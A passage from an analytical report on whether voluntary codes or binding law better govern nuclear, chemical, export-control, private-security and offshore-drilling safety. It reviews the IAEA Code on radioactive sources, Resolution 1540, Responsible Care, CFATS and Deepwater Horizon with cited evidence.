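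McIntosh and Cutler, from Australia's nuclear science organisation and the US State Department, recount the history of the Code in the IAEA's *Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, the proceedings of a 2013 conference in Abu Dhabi. Experts from a small number of countries wrote the first version at two meetings in 2000. They left it non-binding because they could not agree on anything stronger. They were worried about people stealing shiny metal to sell as scrap, and did not consider terrorists. McIntosh and Cutler write that the Code could then have become a document of little practical relevance. It did not, because IAEA staff used it to help developing countries write regulations, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the security of sources urgent.

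The IAEA then asked governments what was wrong with the Code and held three technical meetings in 2002 and 2003. The new version lists 16 isotopes that could cause serious harm. It recommends that governments keep a national register of dangerous sources, control access to them, inspect users and search for "orphan" sources that nobody controls any more. The IAEA's board approved it in September 2003, two years after the attacks, and approved guidance on imports and exports a year later. Work on the Amendment began earlier, but the Amendment did not enter into force until 2016, more than 12 years after the board approved the voluntary Code.

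Uptake of the Code is also high. The IAEA's list, updated in August 2025, has 153 states, up from 119 in late 2013, out of about 180 members. But the Amendment has nearly caught up, with at least 138 parties. The gap is surprisingly small, given that practically every country has radioactive sources and far fewer have nuclear material to protect. Leaving the Code voluntary brought states in sooner, but it is less clear that it brought in many that would never have joined a treaty.

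Reporting gives an even closer comparison. By NTI's count, 73 of the Amendment's 131 parties had met their duty to report their laws by 2023. Under the Code, states may choose to report on their progress every three years, and 67 did so for the Abu Dhabi conference, when 119 had made the commitment. Both rates are about 56 per cent. They aren't fully comparable, because the Code's reports cover practice as well as law and at least one came from a state that had not made the commitment. Still, a legal duty to report doesn't seem to have produced much more reporting than a voluntary arrangement.

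### Incorporation and conduct under the Code

The Code has entered national law in some important places. The American statute of 2005 uses the Code's definitions of the sources it covers, "Category 1" and "Category 2", which are the two most dangerous of the IAEA's five categories. In December 2003, the European Union adopted a binding directive on strong sources that covers many of the same subjects.

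The evidence from Africa is less clear. Elegba and Heard reviewed the African reports for the IAEA proceedings. By 2013, 31 of the region's 52 states supported the Code, up from 18 in 2010, and 19 had sent reports. All 19 had legislation on the safety and security of sources and a register of the most dangerous ones. But many of the laws probably fell short of the Code, and some regulators had no power to enforce them. Only four of the 19 had facilities for managing radioactive waste. The conference's rapporteurs warned that national reports varied too much in scope and detail to show precisely how far states had carried out the Code.

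The Code is weakest on old radioactive sources. A hospital looks after a source it is using because it is valuable, but may be tempted to abandon one that no longer works. Proper disposal costs money and may require a national storage site. The IAEA approved extra guidance on disposal in 2017, and by 2020, according to the UN General Assembly, 39 states had committed to follow it, compared with 140 that supported the Code itself and 123 that supported the guidance on imports and exports. The disposal guidance was newer, so some of the gap may close. But the low figure is what one would expect if governments sign up readily to advice that costs little to follow.

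The evidence on conduct is encouraging but limited. McIntosh and Cutler thought there were fewer serious accidents than in the 1980s and 1990s, and saw "little doubt" that the Code and the work around it had helped. WAM (2013), the Emirati news agency, reported that the president of the conference also credited the Code's first decade with a notable fall in accidents. Neither gave before-and-after figures. Even with such figures, it would be hard to isolate the Code's effect, because the United States and Australia were paying for better locks, alarms and training in other countries over the same period. McIntosh and Cutler were less satisfied with security than with safety, and counted many developed countries among the laggards.

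Thefts have continued. In December 2013, weeks after the conference, thieves in Mexico hijacked a truck carrying cobalt-60. The American Nuclear Society reports that most of the material states list as stolen or lost still consists of industrial and medical sources. Writing the Code into law doesn't close every gap, either. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had used fake companies and forged licences to buy Category 3 material from two American suppliers. The Code covers Category 3, but the 2005 statute's definition stops at Category 2.

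### The proposal for a convention

Some governments wanted a binding text from early on. According to the IAEA, a workshop of African countries in Addis Ababa in April 2001 asked the agency to give the Code "a legally binding effect". This is a problem for the argument about participation, which tends to assume that countries with weak regulators would be the first to refuse a treaty.

The idea of a binding convention was considered most seriously at Abu Dhabi. The IAEA recorded that supporters said a binding text would have more clout, while opponents doubted that it would attract as many states as the Code. The published accounts do not name the countries on either side. According to the closing remarks that WAM printed, opponents also argued that a convention might leave out some of the Code's contents, would take far longer to negotiate and ratify, and might conflict with the Code while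 both were in use.

Herbach (2014), in *Nuclear Security Summit preview*, argued for a convention, under which reporting could be compulsory and governments could refuse to supply sources to a country that broke the rules. He thought most resistance came from a belief that a convention would add little to what already existed. But nobody knew how far the 119 states had put the Code into practice, so in his view nobody could be confident it was working well enough.

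The opponents' fear that binding rules would contain less detail is fairly convincing, because the Amendment kept so little of the detail in the IAEA's recommendations on nuclear material. Their fear that fewer states would take part looks weaker now than it did in 2013, because many have since joined the Amendment.

In 2014 a draft UN General Assembly resolution noted that the conference had encouraged a working group to assess the idea. The version that governments adopted, *Preventing the acquisition by terrorists of radioactive sources*, mentions only "further assessment of the merits". In September 2014 the IAEA resolution *Measures to strengthen international cooperation in nuclear, radiation, transport and waste safety* called for more commitments to the Code and a list of actions to improve its implementation.

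Germany kept pressing for a binding convention. In September 2016 its radiation protection office (BfS) invited 79 experts from 19 countries to Berlin, and most of them thought a convention unnecessary, according to BfS's *Outcome of the International Workshop on the Security of Sealed Radioactive Sources*. They wanted governments to work harder to carry out the Code and to report on it consistently. That December a German minister still told an IAEA conference that it was time for an "internationally binding framework" (German Federal Environment Ministry, *Parliamentary State Secretary Schwarzelühr-Sutter warns*, 2016). Governments have not opened negotiations on one. NTI (2023) still considered the barriers facing a determined terrorist "frighteningly low" where the law did not require adequate protection.

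### When governments cannot agree on a voluntary text

Voluntary agreement is harder to reach than the Code's quick revision suggests. Between 2010 and 2013, governments discussed another code, for scrap metal that accidentally contains radioactive material, but they never adopted it. In February 2014 the IAEA published the results of the meetings instead. The issue was largely who should pay when a port finds a radioactive container, and making the text voluntary didn't settle that.

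Ports, airports and carriers often refuse radioactive cargo that complies with all the regulations, including medical supplies, and the nuclear industry has complained about this for more than two decades. An IAEA working group drafted a code of conduct to reduce these refusals, but the WNTI reports that governments meeting in Vienna in July 2024 could not even agree to keep developing it. World Nuclear News' *Multinational effort to tackle denial and delay of shipments of radioactive material* describes its replacement, a non-binding joint statement that countries can choose to sign.

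Voluntary texts save years because they don't need ratification, but governments can still disagree over what the texts should say. Work on the Code moved quickly in 2002 and 2003 because governments were frightened and mostly wanted the same thing.

### Export controls and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters met in London and agreed on guidelines that no treaty backs, which the IAEA published in 1978. One part covers specifically nuclear items such as reactors and fuel. A second, from 1992, covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools that can make either car parts or centrifuges for enriching uranium. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus.

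The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists are probably the best example of a voluntary text that becomes binding within each country. Members write the lists into their export laws, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence commits an offence. The European Union copies them into a regularly updated regulation that applies directly in all its member states. India is still outside the group but has matched its own lists to the group's.

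The guidelines also support the claim about ambition. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an exporter must make sure IAEA inspectors can check the particular material or equipment it supplies. In 1992 the group went further and agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that put *all* their nuclear material under inspection. It exempted the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. Amending the treaty would have required the consent of far more governments, including many buyers that disliked the idea.

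Members have broken or bent the 1992 condition when it mattered to them. Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001 although most of the group objected. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier deal covered them. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from the condition altogether. The guidelines contain no penalties, so none of these governments faced one under them. The guidelines almost certainly made it harder to buy parts for a bomb programme, as some programmes' reliance on smuggling suggests, but nobody can say how many programmes they stopped.

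Countries outside the group posed a bigger problem. In 2003 investigators found that a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling centrifuge technology to Libya, with parts from a workshop in Malaysia. Malaysia was not a member and had no comprehensive export control law.

### Resolution 1540 and the matrix

President Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution on the subject in September 2003, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on every member state. Each government must have "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of the relevant goods, and on the financing and transport of such trade. It must also set penalties for people who break them.

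A footnote in the resolution defines the goods as those that multilateral treaties and "arrangements" cover or that appear on national control lists. The resolution doesn't name the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but "arrangements" is the diplomatic word for groups like it. The resolution also urges governments without a control list to draw one up, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the suppliers' lists.

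The matrix adds some pressure. It is a grid of about 390 fields that the Council's experts fill in for each country, using the suppliers' guidelines as informal guidance. The experts work from the government's own reports and other official information. A typical field concerns one duty, such as licensing the export of nuclear items, and the experts record whether the country has a law on it and the means to enforce that law. Khripunov describes the matrix as a tool for evaluating compliance. The Council's 1540 committee, which the experts serve, says it is not one and that it exists to help states carry out the resolution. Either way, officials in a country that never agreed to the guidelines can see which fields their own law leaves empty.

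Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which introduced control lists and heavy penalties, is the clearest case of the resolution having its intended effect. The resolution doesn't deserve all the credit, because the United States had also been pressing Malaysia since the Khan affair. Almost every UN member has now sent the committee at least one report, and in 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032. However, in NTI's 2023 index, which covers 46 countries with nuclear facilities, plus Taiwan, scores for implementing the resolution dropped in 11 of them, and the average, though still high, fell for the first time. These countries have nuclear regulators and some money to pay them, so the rest of the world is unlikely to be doing better.

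UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a difficult case for the view that voluntary rules are best. The Council adopted it in seven months, about as fast as any voluntary code, and it bound every country, including those that would never have joined the suppliers' group. But the Council could require "appropriate effective" controls only because the phrase is vague and doesn't commit countries to a particular list, and it left the detail to the voluntary texts. The resolution and those texts together have worked better than the texts could have alone. Adopting the resolution also depended on the Council's permanent members wanting the same thing, as they did in 2004.

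### Private military companies

In September 2007, guards from the American security company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had already begun talks on how international law applied to such companies. A year later 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, agreed on the Montreux Document.

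The document's first part restates 27 points of existing law, mostly from the Geneva Conventions and human rights treaties, and these bind states whether or not they support the document. The second part lists 73 good practices for states that hire the companies, states where they work and states where they are based. For example, a government should check a company's record and the training of its staff before giving it a contract or licence. Combining the two parts was clever, because a government that supports the document also accepts its reading of what the law already requires. A respectable number of states, around 60, now support it, as do the European Union, NATO and the OSCE, a European security organisation.

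Switzerland went furthest in its own law. A statute in force since 2015 bans companies based there from taking a direct part in hostilities abroad, and requires those that provide security services abroad to join an international code of conduct for the industry. Companies, governments and human rights groups wrote that code in 2010, partly to turn the Montreux principles into duties for companies. A Geneva association founded in 2013 certifies and monitors its members and hears complaints. The US State Department has made membership in the association a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats.

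It is much harder to tell whether guards behave better. A study for the Montreux Document's fifth anniversary by DCAF, a research centre in Geneva, found gaps in licensing and too few resources to monitor companies, particularly abroad. Nobody seems to have compared abuses before and after the document was adopted in 2008, and the end of the large American deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan would distort any comparison. The document played no part in the Nisour Square case, in which guards were imprisoned under American criminal law until President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

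Other governments did not think the Montreux Document was enough. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Council voted 32 to 12 to set up a working group on regulating private military and security companies, including the option of a binding treaty. The United States and European members voted against, and several opponents preferred to build on Montreux. In 2017 the Council created a new group to draft a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", wording that reflected continued disagreement among governments about whether it should be binding. That group has produced several drafts but no treaty.

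Supporters of voluntary rules can say that Montreux produced a text within two years, while the treaty talks have produced nothing in more than fifteen. Critics can reply that the talks have failed partly because the countries where most of the companies are based already had a voluntary text to point to. Both may be true. The 2010 vote suggests that the opponents would have resisted a treaty anyway, since several of them rely on these companies, but Montreux made it easier for them to do so without appearing indifferent.

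### Critical infrastructure

In February 2017 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2341 on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids, airports and water systems, from terrorist attack. Unlike Resolution 1540, it mostly encourages and calls upon states to act rather than requiring them to. In 2018 the UN's counter-terrorism bodies and Interpol followed it with a compendium of good practices, which they updated in 2022. The compendium collects examples of how governments decide which sites are critical, share information with the companies that own them, and plan for an attack.

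Little is known about how the compendium is used. States don't sign it or write letters about it, so there is no count of how many follow it. The UN has drawn on it in training workshops, but attendance shows only that officials heard the advice. There appears to be no published study of which laws it influenced or whether it has made any site safer. Council experts look at infrastructure protection when they visit countries to review their counter-terrorism measures, but their reports usually stay confidential.

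Tracing the compendium's influence would be difficult because much of it describes national laws that already existed, so a country whose law resembles it may have been one of the models. The European Union passed a stronger directive on critical entities in 2022, four years after the compendium first appeared, but that directive replaced one from 2008, so the EU's binding rules predate the compendium.

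The compendium is a useful check on the other cases. The Code has a list of supporters and meetings every three years, and the suppliers' guidelines are backed by export licences. Many voluntary texts have none of these and are probably more typical.

### States that stay out

The main objection to voluntary rules is that the states that most need them can decline them. Russia never supported the Montreux Document, and the Wagner Group, a Russian company with close ties to the state, later fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Russia, China and 16 other countries also did not join the 2014 summit pledge on the IAEA's security recommendations (The Moscow Times, 2014).

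The more a voluntary text demands, the fewer states join it. At the same summit, 23 states promised to secure all their Category 1 sources by 2016, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2014). The deadline made this promise more demanding than anything in the Code. For comparison, NTI later noted that the IAEA had 167 members. Supporters of voluntary rules claim both ambition and wide participation, and they can usually point to examples of each, but seldom to a single document that has both.

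The usual reply is that these states can also decline a treaty. This is correct and greatly weakens the objection. About thirty countries still haven't joined either the nuclear material convention or its Amendment. Only the Security Council can bind a state without its consent, and Russia or China could veto any attempt to bind them.

Some states that haven't committed to a text aren't really refusing it. African support for the Code grew quickly while the IAEA and foreign governments were helping to set up regulators there. States that haven't made the commitment can also attend the Code's review meetings and hear how others apply it. Attending is probably worth more to a ministry with three inspectors than a treaty obligation it could not meet.

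The strongest reply is that exporters can apply a voluntary rule to states that never accepted it. Under the guidance on exports of radioactive sources, the selling country should check that the buyer has a licence and that the buyer's government can control the source. A country that ignores the Code completely may still have to satisfy Canada, one of the main producers of cobalt-60, before its hospitals get any. The suppliers' guidelines also constrain buyers who had no say in them. These controls sometimes fail, and some African regulators complained in 2013 that exporters sent them dangerous sources without telling them first.

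This helps only when the outsiders need to buy something. Russia didn't need anyone's licence to send Wagner to Mali, and a government that produces its own uranium and guards it badly has no supplier to satisfy.

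## The view that industry codes delay law and serve their authors

Sceptics think companies write codes mainly to avoid laws. A disaster at one company damages the whole industry's reputation, because the public can't tell careful firms from careless ones. The industry's trade association then announces a code of conduct. Legislators who were considering a statute can wait to see whether the code works, and campaigners find it harder to argue that nobody is doing anything. Every member benefits from the reduced pressure, including those that spend nothing on following the code, so if the association can't punish them, a cynical manager will sign and carry on as before.

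Economists call this last problem moral hazard. A related problem is adverse selection, in which firms with poor records have the most to gain from membership. They need the good name, and they can get it without earning it because outsiders can't easily see how well a company runs its plants. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), add a legal motive for joining. After an accident, a company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

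Barnett and King note that American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, often forbids trade associations to control or punish their members. Yet the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the remaining few to comply.

The best evidence for this view comes from studies that measured what American chemical companies did after adopting a code. It is much harder to show that a code delayed a law.

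### Forms of capture

An industry can capture a rule in several ways. Its association may write the first draft that anyone discusses, which is easy to establish but proves little by itself. The text may also be so vague that nobody can break it. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies may also assess themselves. Under Responsible Care, each chief executive signed an annual report on the company's own progress, and the association let companies move "at the pace that's right for them".

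Displacement, in which a weak text takes the place of a stricter one, can do more harm and is harder to prove, because it depends on what a government would otherwise have done. The best evidence is a stalled bill or a regulator's written explanation of why it is holding off.

Companies can also benefit from rules that are too demanding. A large firm may welcome a strict law because it can afford auditors and fences whose cost would ruin a small competitor. Industry support or opposition is therefore weak evidence about whether a law serves the public.

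### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry developed Responsible Care soon afterwards, and the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted it in October 1989. The industry needed a better reputation, because the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. This fits Jennifer Nash's finding that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that people regard as unsafe or unable to control themselves. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care.

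The American version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored it, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox could test the results because Bhopal had also led to a law that, since 1987, has required American manufacturers to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The list of chemicals includes food colouring and phosgene, a poison gas used in war, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally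 emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant only with itself over time. But that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it would be hard to detect any effect this way. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that Responsible Care did harm, and more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster than other companies.

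The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect.

The evidence for adverse selection, in which polluters join a code for cover, is weaker than it looks. In 1990 the members were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business, and were more often in dirty lines of business. But the association dated from 1872 and imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, so the 1990 membership is little evidence of who found the code attractive. Companies that joined later would be better evidence, and King and Lenox found no sign of dirty firms rushing to join or clean ones leaving.

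Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for existing differences between members and non-members. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relied on the rule that a company joins with all its plants. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and its Louisiana plant enters the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the programme's effect. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

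They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of progress. This may be because membership reduced pressure from campaigners and inspectors, so managers made less effort.

The size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and found no reduction on average. Only some versions of the analysis showed an increase in air pollution relative to plant size, of 7 to 9 per cent. In all these results, members did not cut pollution faster than comparable firms, which is what matters most for judging the code.

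### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 serious accidents per 100 members' plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. They counted an accident as serious if it killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

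The larger figure depends heavily on the statistical model. In the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after the model adjusts for which companies join, and it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The model also predicts, impossibly, that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 of just the kinds that the codes were meant to prevent. The programme probably did reduce accidents, but the smaller estimate is safer to use.

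A code can reduce accidents without reducing pollution because accidents can cost companies more. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, while routine releases of a chemical that the law doesn't limit may cost the company nothing. Also, cutting pollution often requires rebuilding part of the plant, whereas managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged them to do so through safety audits, reports that chief executives had to sign, and regional meetings where executives from leading firms pressed the laggards.

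Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation. This seems right, but it limits how much the accident study supports the case for voluntary codes, because Responsible Care appears to have worked where companies already had good financial reasons to improve and a workplace safety regulator could fine them.

### Outside certification

Critics had long complained that nobody checked what members said about themselves. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry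 peers in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations. When the group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

In June 2002 the ACC approved a stronger system that required every member, from 2005, to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), ACC representative Terry Yosie had already used the reform to answer Lenox's research, pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification.

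Certification made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions when they compared members with other companies at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. In their 2014 draft, they had also found that from 1995 onwards members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies. The programme's early advantage may have disappeared because the rest of the industry caught up.

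These studies could have missed a modest improvement, but they give some reason to doubt that outside checks are enough to fix a weak code. The auditors certified a company's management system, and a company can track its emissions well without reducing them.

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses this research, argues that effective programmes also need the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners. The safety institute that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had the threat of regulation behind it. Its staff inspect members' plants, and an operator with bad results risked much more than a chemical company that failed its audit. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

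### Chemical site security after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant near a city. That October, Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill to make companies prepare security plans and consider using safer chemicals. In June 2002 the ACC adopted a Security Code, which required members to assess their sites and improve protection. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Corzine bill the next month, but the chemical and oil industries lobbied hard against it and the full Senate never voted on it.

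Congress finally gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) authority over chemical site security in October 2006. The department's 2007 rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), required high-risk plants to meet 18 performance standards on subjects such as fences, background checks and computer security. The law did not require safer chemicals, and it barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking any particular measure.

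This is fairly good evidence that the industry's code displaced law. A stricter bill stalled while the industry promoted its code, and a weaker law passed about five years after the attacks. But lobbyists could probably have stopped the bill without a code, and the ACC later campaigned for a federal law. Its members were already paying for better security, while many competitors outside the association were not.

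In Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks*, Brian Harrell, a former official responsible for the programme, says that chemical companies love CFATS "because the standards never mature". He adds that companies pay almost no fines and that their compliance costs never rise. The ACC cited a government finding that facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60 per cent, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Both claims can be true, because a rule can produce a large improvement in its first years and then require nothing new.

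### The lapse of the federal rules

CFATS would expire unless Congress kept extending it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that an attempt to take up the bill in the Senate failed on 26 July, shortly before the recess. Senator Rand Paul objected that the programme duplicated other regulations and that its costs kept new companies out of the business. The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

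GAO's *Chemical Security*, published on 8 September 2026, describes the programme as discontinued, and Congress appears not to have revived it by early December. When the programme lapsed, its rules covered about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 facilities that handled hazardous chemicals. The companies that run the covered facilities now decide for themselves how much security they need.

The most serious loss may be the screening of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't consult themselves. The programme had screened about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. Officials told Industrial Cyber that they had been receiving about 9,000 names a month (*CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*). At that rate, about 360,000 people would have gone unscreened by December 2026. If matches were as frequent as before,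 about nine of them would be on the watchlist. This is a rough estimate, and being on the list doesn't mean someone is planning an attack.

Nobody knows how much worse security has become. The responsible agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has not assessed the effects, and GAO could not use the old inspection data because CISA no longer keeps them in a reliable form.

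CISA offers a voluntary substitute called ChemLock, with free site assessments, training and exercises. But the number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the agency cut most of the site assessments. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to screen staff voluntarily. DHS disagreed, partly because it no longer had the legal framework the old programme had worked under. The Congressional Research Service notes that CISA had also kept its voluntary guidance up to date using incident reports that the binding programme required companies to file.

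A binding rule can be less durable than a voluntary one. When CFATS lapsed, the ACC's Security Code still applied to the association's members because it did not depend on a vote in Congress. CFATS was vulnerable because it had an expiry date. Its supporters had to win a new vote every few years, whereas opponents of a permanent statute would have had to find a majority for repeal. CISA had long favoured longer renewals so that companies could plan their security budgets years ahead.

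This case also complicates the sceptics' account of what companies want. The main trade associations wanted to keep the binding rule, and its best-known opponent objected on behalf of companies that might find it too expensive to enter the business. Established firms may have supported renewal because the rule made it harder for competitors to enter, or because they wanted their neighbours' plants to be secure.

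### Offshore drilling

The oil industry provides better evidence that a voluntary text delayed a law. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, then the federal regulator for offshore drilling, proposed that companies run formal safety management programmes. These set out how a company analyses hazards, approves changes to equipment, trains workers and investigates accidents. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for oil companies and writes their technical standards, published a voluntary version in 1993 as Recommended Practice 75. The regulator decided to see how many companies adopted it before making a rule.

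The regulator asked for comments on a possible rule in 2006 but did not propose one until June 2009, when it sought to make four parts of the recommended practice compulsory. That September, BP wrote that voluntary programmes were still very successful and that it did not support such prescriptive regulations.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The well leaked oil for 87 days. In October the government made all of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory by reference, 17 years after the API published it. In new drilling rules that month, the government also told companies to read every "should" in an incorporated industry document as "must". Companies objected that the authors had chosen the word deliberately, and the regulator dropped the instruction in 2012.

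Britain moved much faster after a similar disaster. An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and from 1992 British regulations required operators to show in a formal "safety case" that they had identified and controlled the major hazards on each installation. President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster compared the two approaches and reported in January 2011 that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The North Sea and the Gulf differ in other ways, such as the mix of work and the use of contractors, so the comparison can't show how many deaths an earlier American rule would have prevented.

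The commission found that the API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could easily achieve, instead of the industry's best practice. It also thought that the API could not be relied on to write safety standards while it was the industry's chief lobbyist. The API regularly opposed safety rules that would raise costs. Government regulations relied on the API's standards, so weaknesses in those standards became weaknesses in federal law.

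The commission still wanted the industry to police itself, alongside a stronger regulator, and its main model was the nuclear operators' institute. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say that it also recommended copying Responsible Care, and point out that nobody had yet shown that this chemical industry programme reduced accidents. The commission insisted that any new safety body should be independent of the API, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the API. Revised federal rules in 2013 required companies to use outside auditors for their safety programmes, and the regulator later approved the centre to accredit those auditors.

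### The case for letting industry write the text

Defenders of industry codes reply that somebody has to write the technical detail and that companies know most about their own plants. A regulator that can't match oil companies' salaries will struggle to hire people who understand deepwater wells, and the commission itself criticised the government's lack of expertise. Rules written by people who don't understand the equipment may be useless or even dangerous.

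A code also gives regulators a text they can adopt quickly. The offshore rule appeared within six months of the explosion because the government could incorporate an existing document that many companies already followed. Writing a comparable standard from scratch would probably have taken years.

Responsible Care also counts against the claim that codes delay law, because it did not stop legislators from acting on the danger that Bhopal had exposed. In 1986 Congress required companies to disclose toxic releases, and in 1990 it strengthened the Clean Air Act. A new federal rule on process safety followed in 1992. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) notes that the chemical industry was developing its programme around the same time as Congress was debating the Clean Air Act amendments, and that the two had much in common. The amendments required plants to list their hazardous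 chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen and carry out a plan to prevent one.

Sceptics can point to evidence of what the industry intended. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study that examined once-confidential industry association documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Congress also took until 2016 to overhaul the main American chemical safety statute, passed in 1976. But the industry's intention to delay laws doesn't prove that the code delayed them, and legislators had plenty of other reasons to leave the old statute alone.

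The argument from expertise justifies consulting the industry, but it doesn't require the regulator to give the drafting to a lobbying organisation. Engineers from oil companies can contribute to a standard without the API controlling the result. Regulators can also hire some experts of their own and compare an industry text with foreign rules, as the commission did.

The argument about speed depends on how long the regulator waits to use the text. The British government began consulting on a law for connected devices seven months after it published its voluntary code. The American offshore regulator had a suitable text in 1993 but did not make it compulsory until after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

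## What turns a recommendation into law

The three views lead to different explanations of the American offshore drilling rule. Someone who thinks law grows out of practice would point to the many companies that already followed the industry's standard by 2010. A sceptic would reply that they had followed it for years, and that the law changed only after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Supporters of voluntary rules between states might add that a single government, unlike a group of them, can act without getting others to agree.

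One case can't show what turns a recommendation into law, so it helps to compare fields where disaster struck while a voluntary text was available with a field that has had no similar disaster. The disasters considered here are the Chernobyl accident and the attacks of September 2001, and the comparison field is the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### Nuclear accidents and Chernobyl

In January 1984 the IAEA published guidelines on helping another country after a nuclear accident, and a year later guidelines on warning other countries about one. *The IAEA Emergency Response System* traces both to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to this advice but no binding rules.

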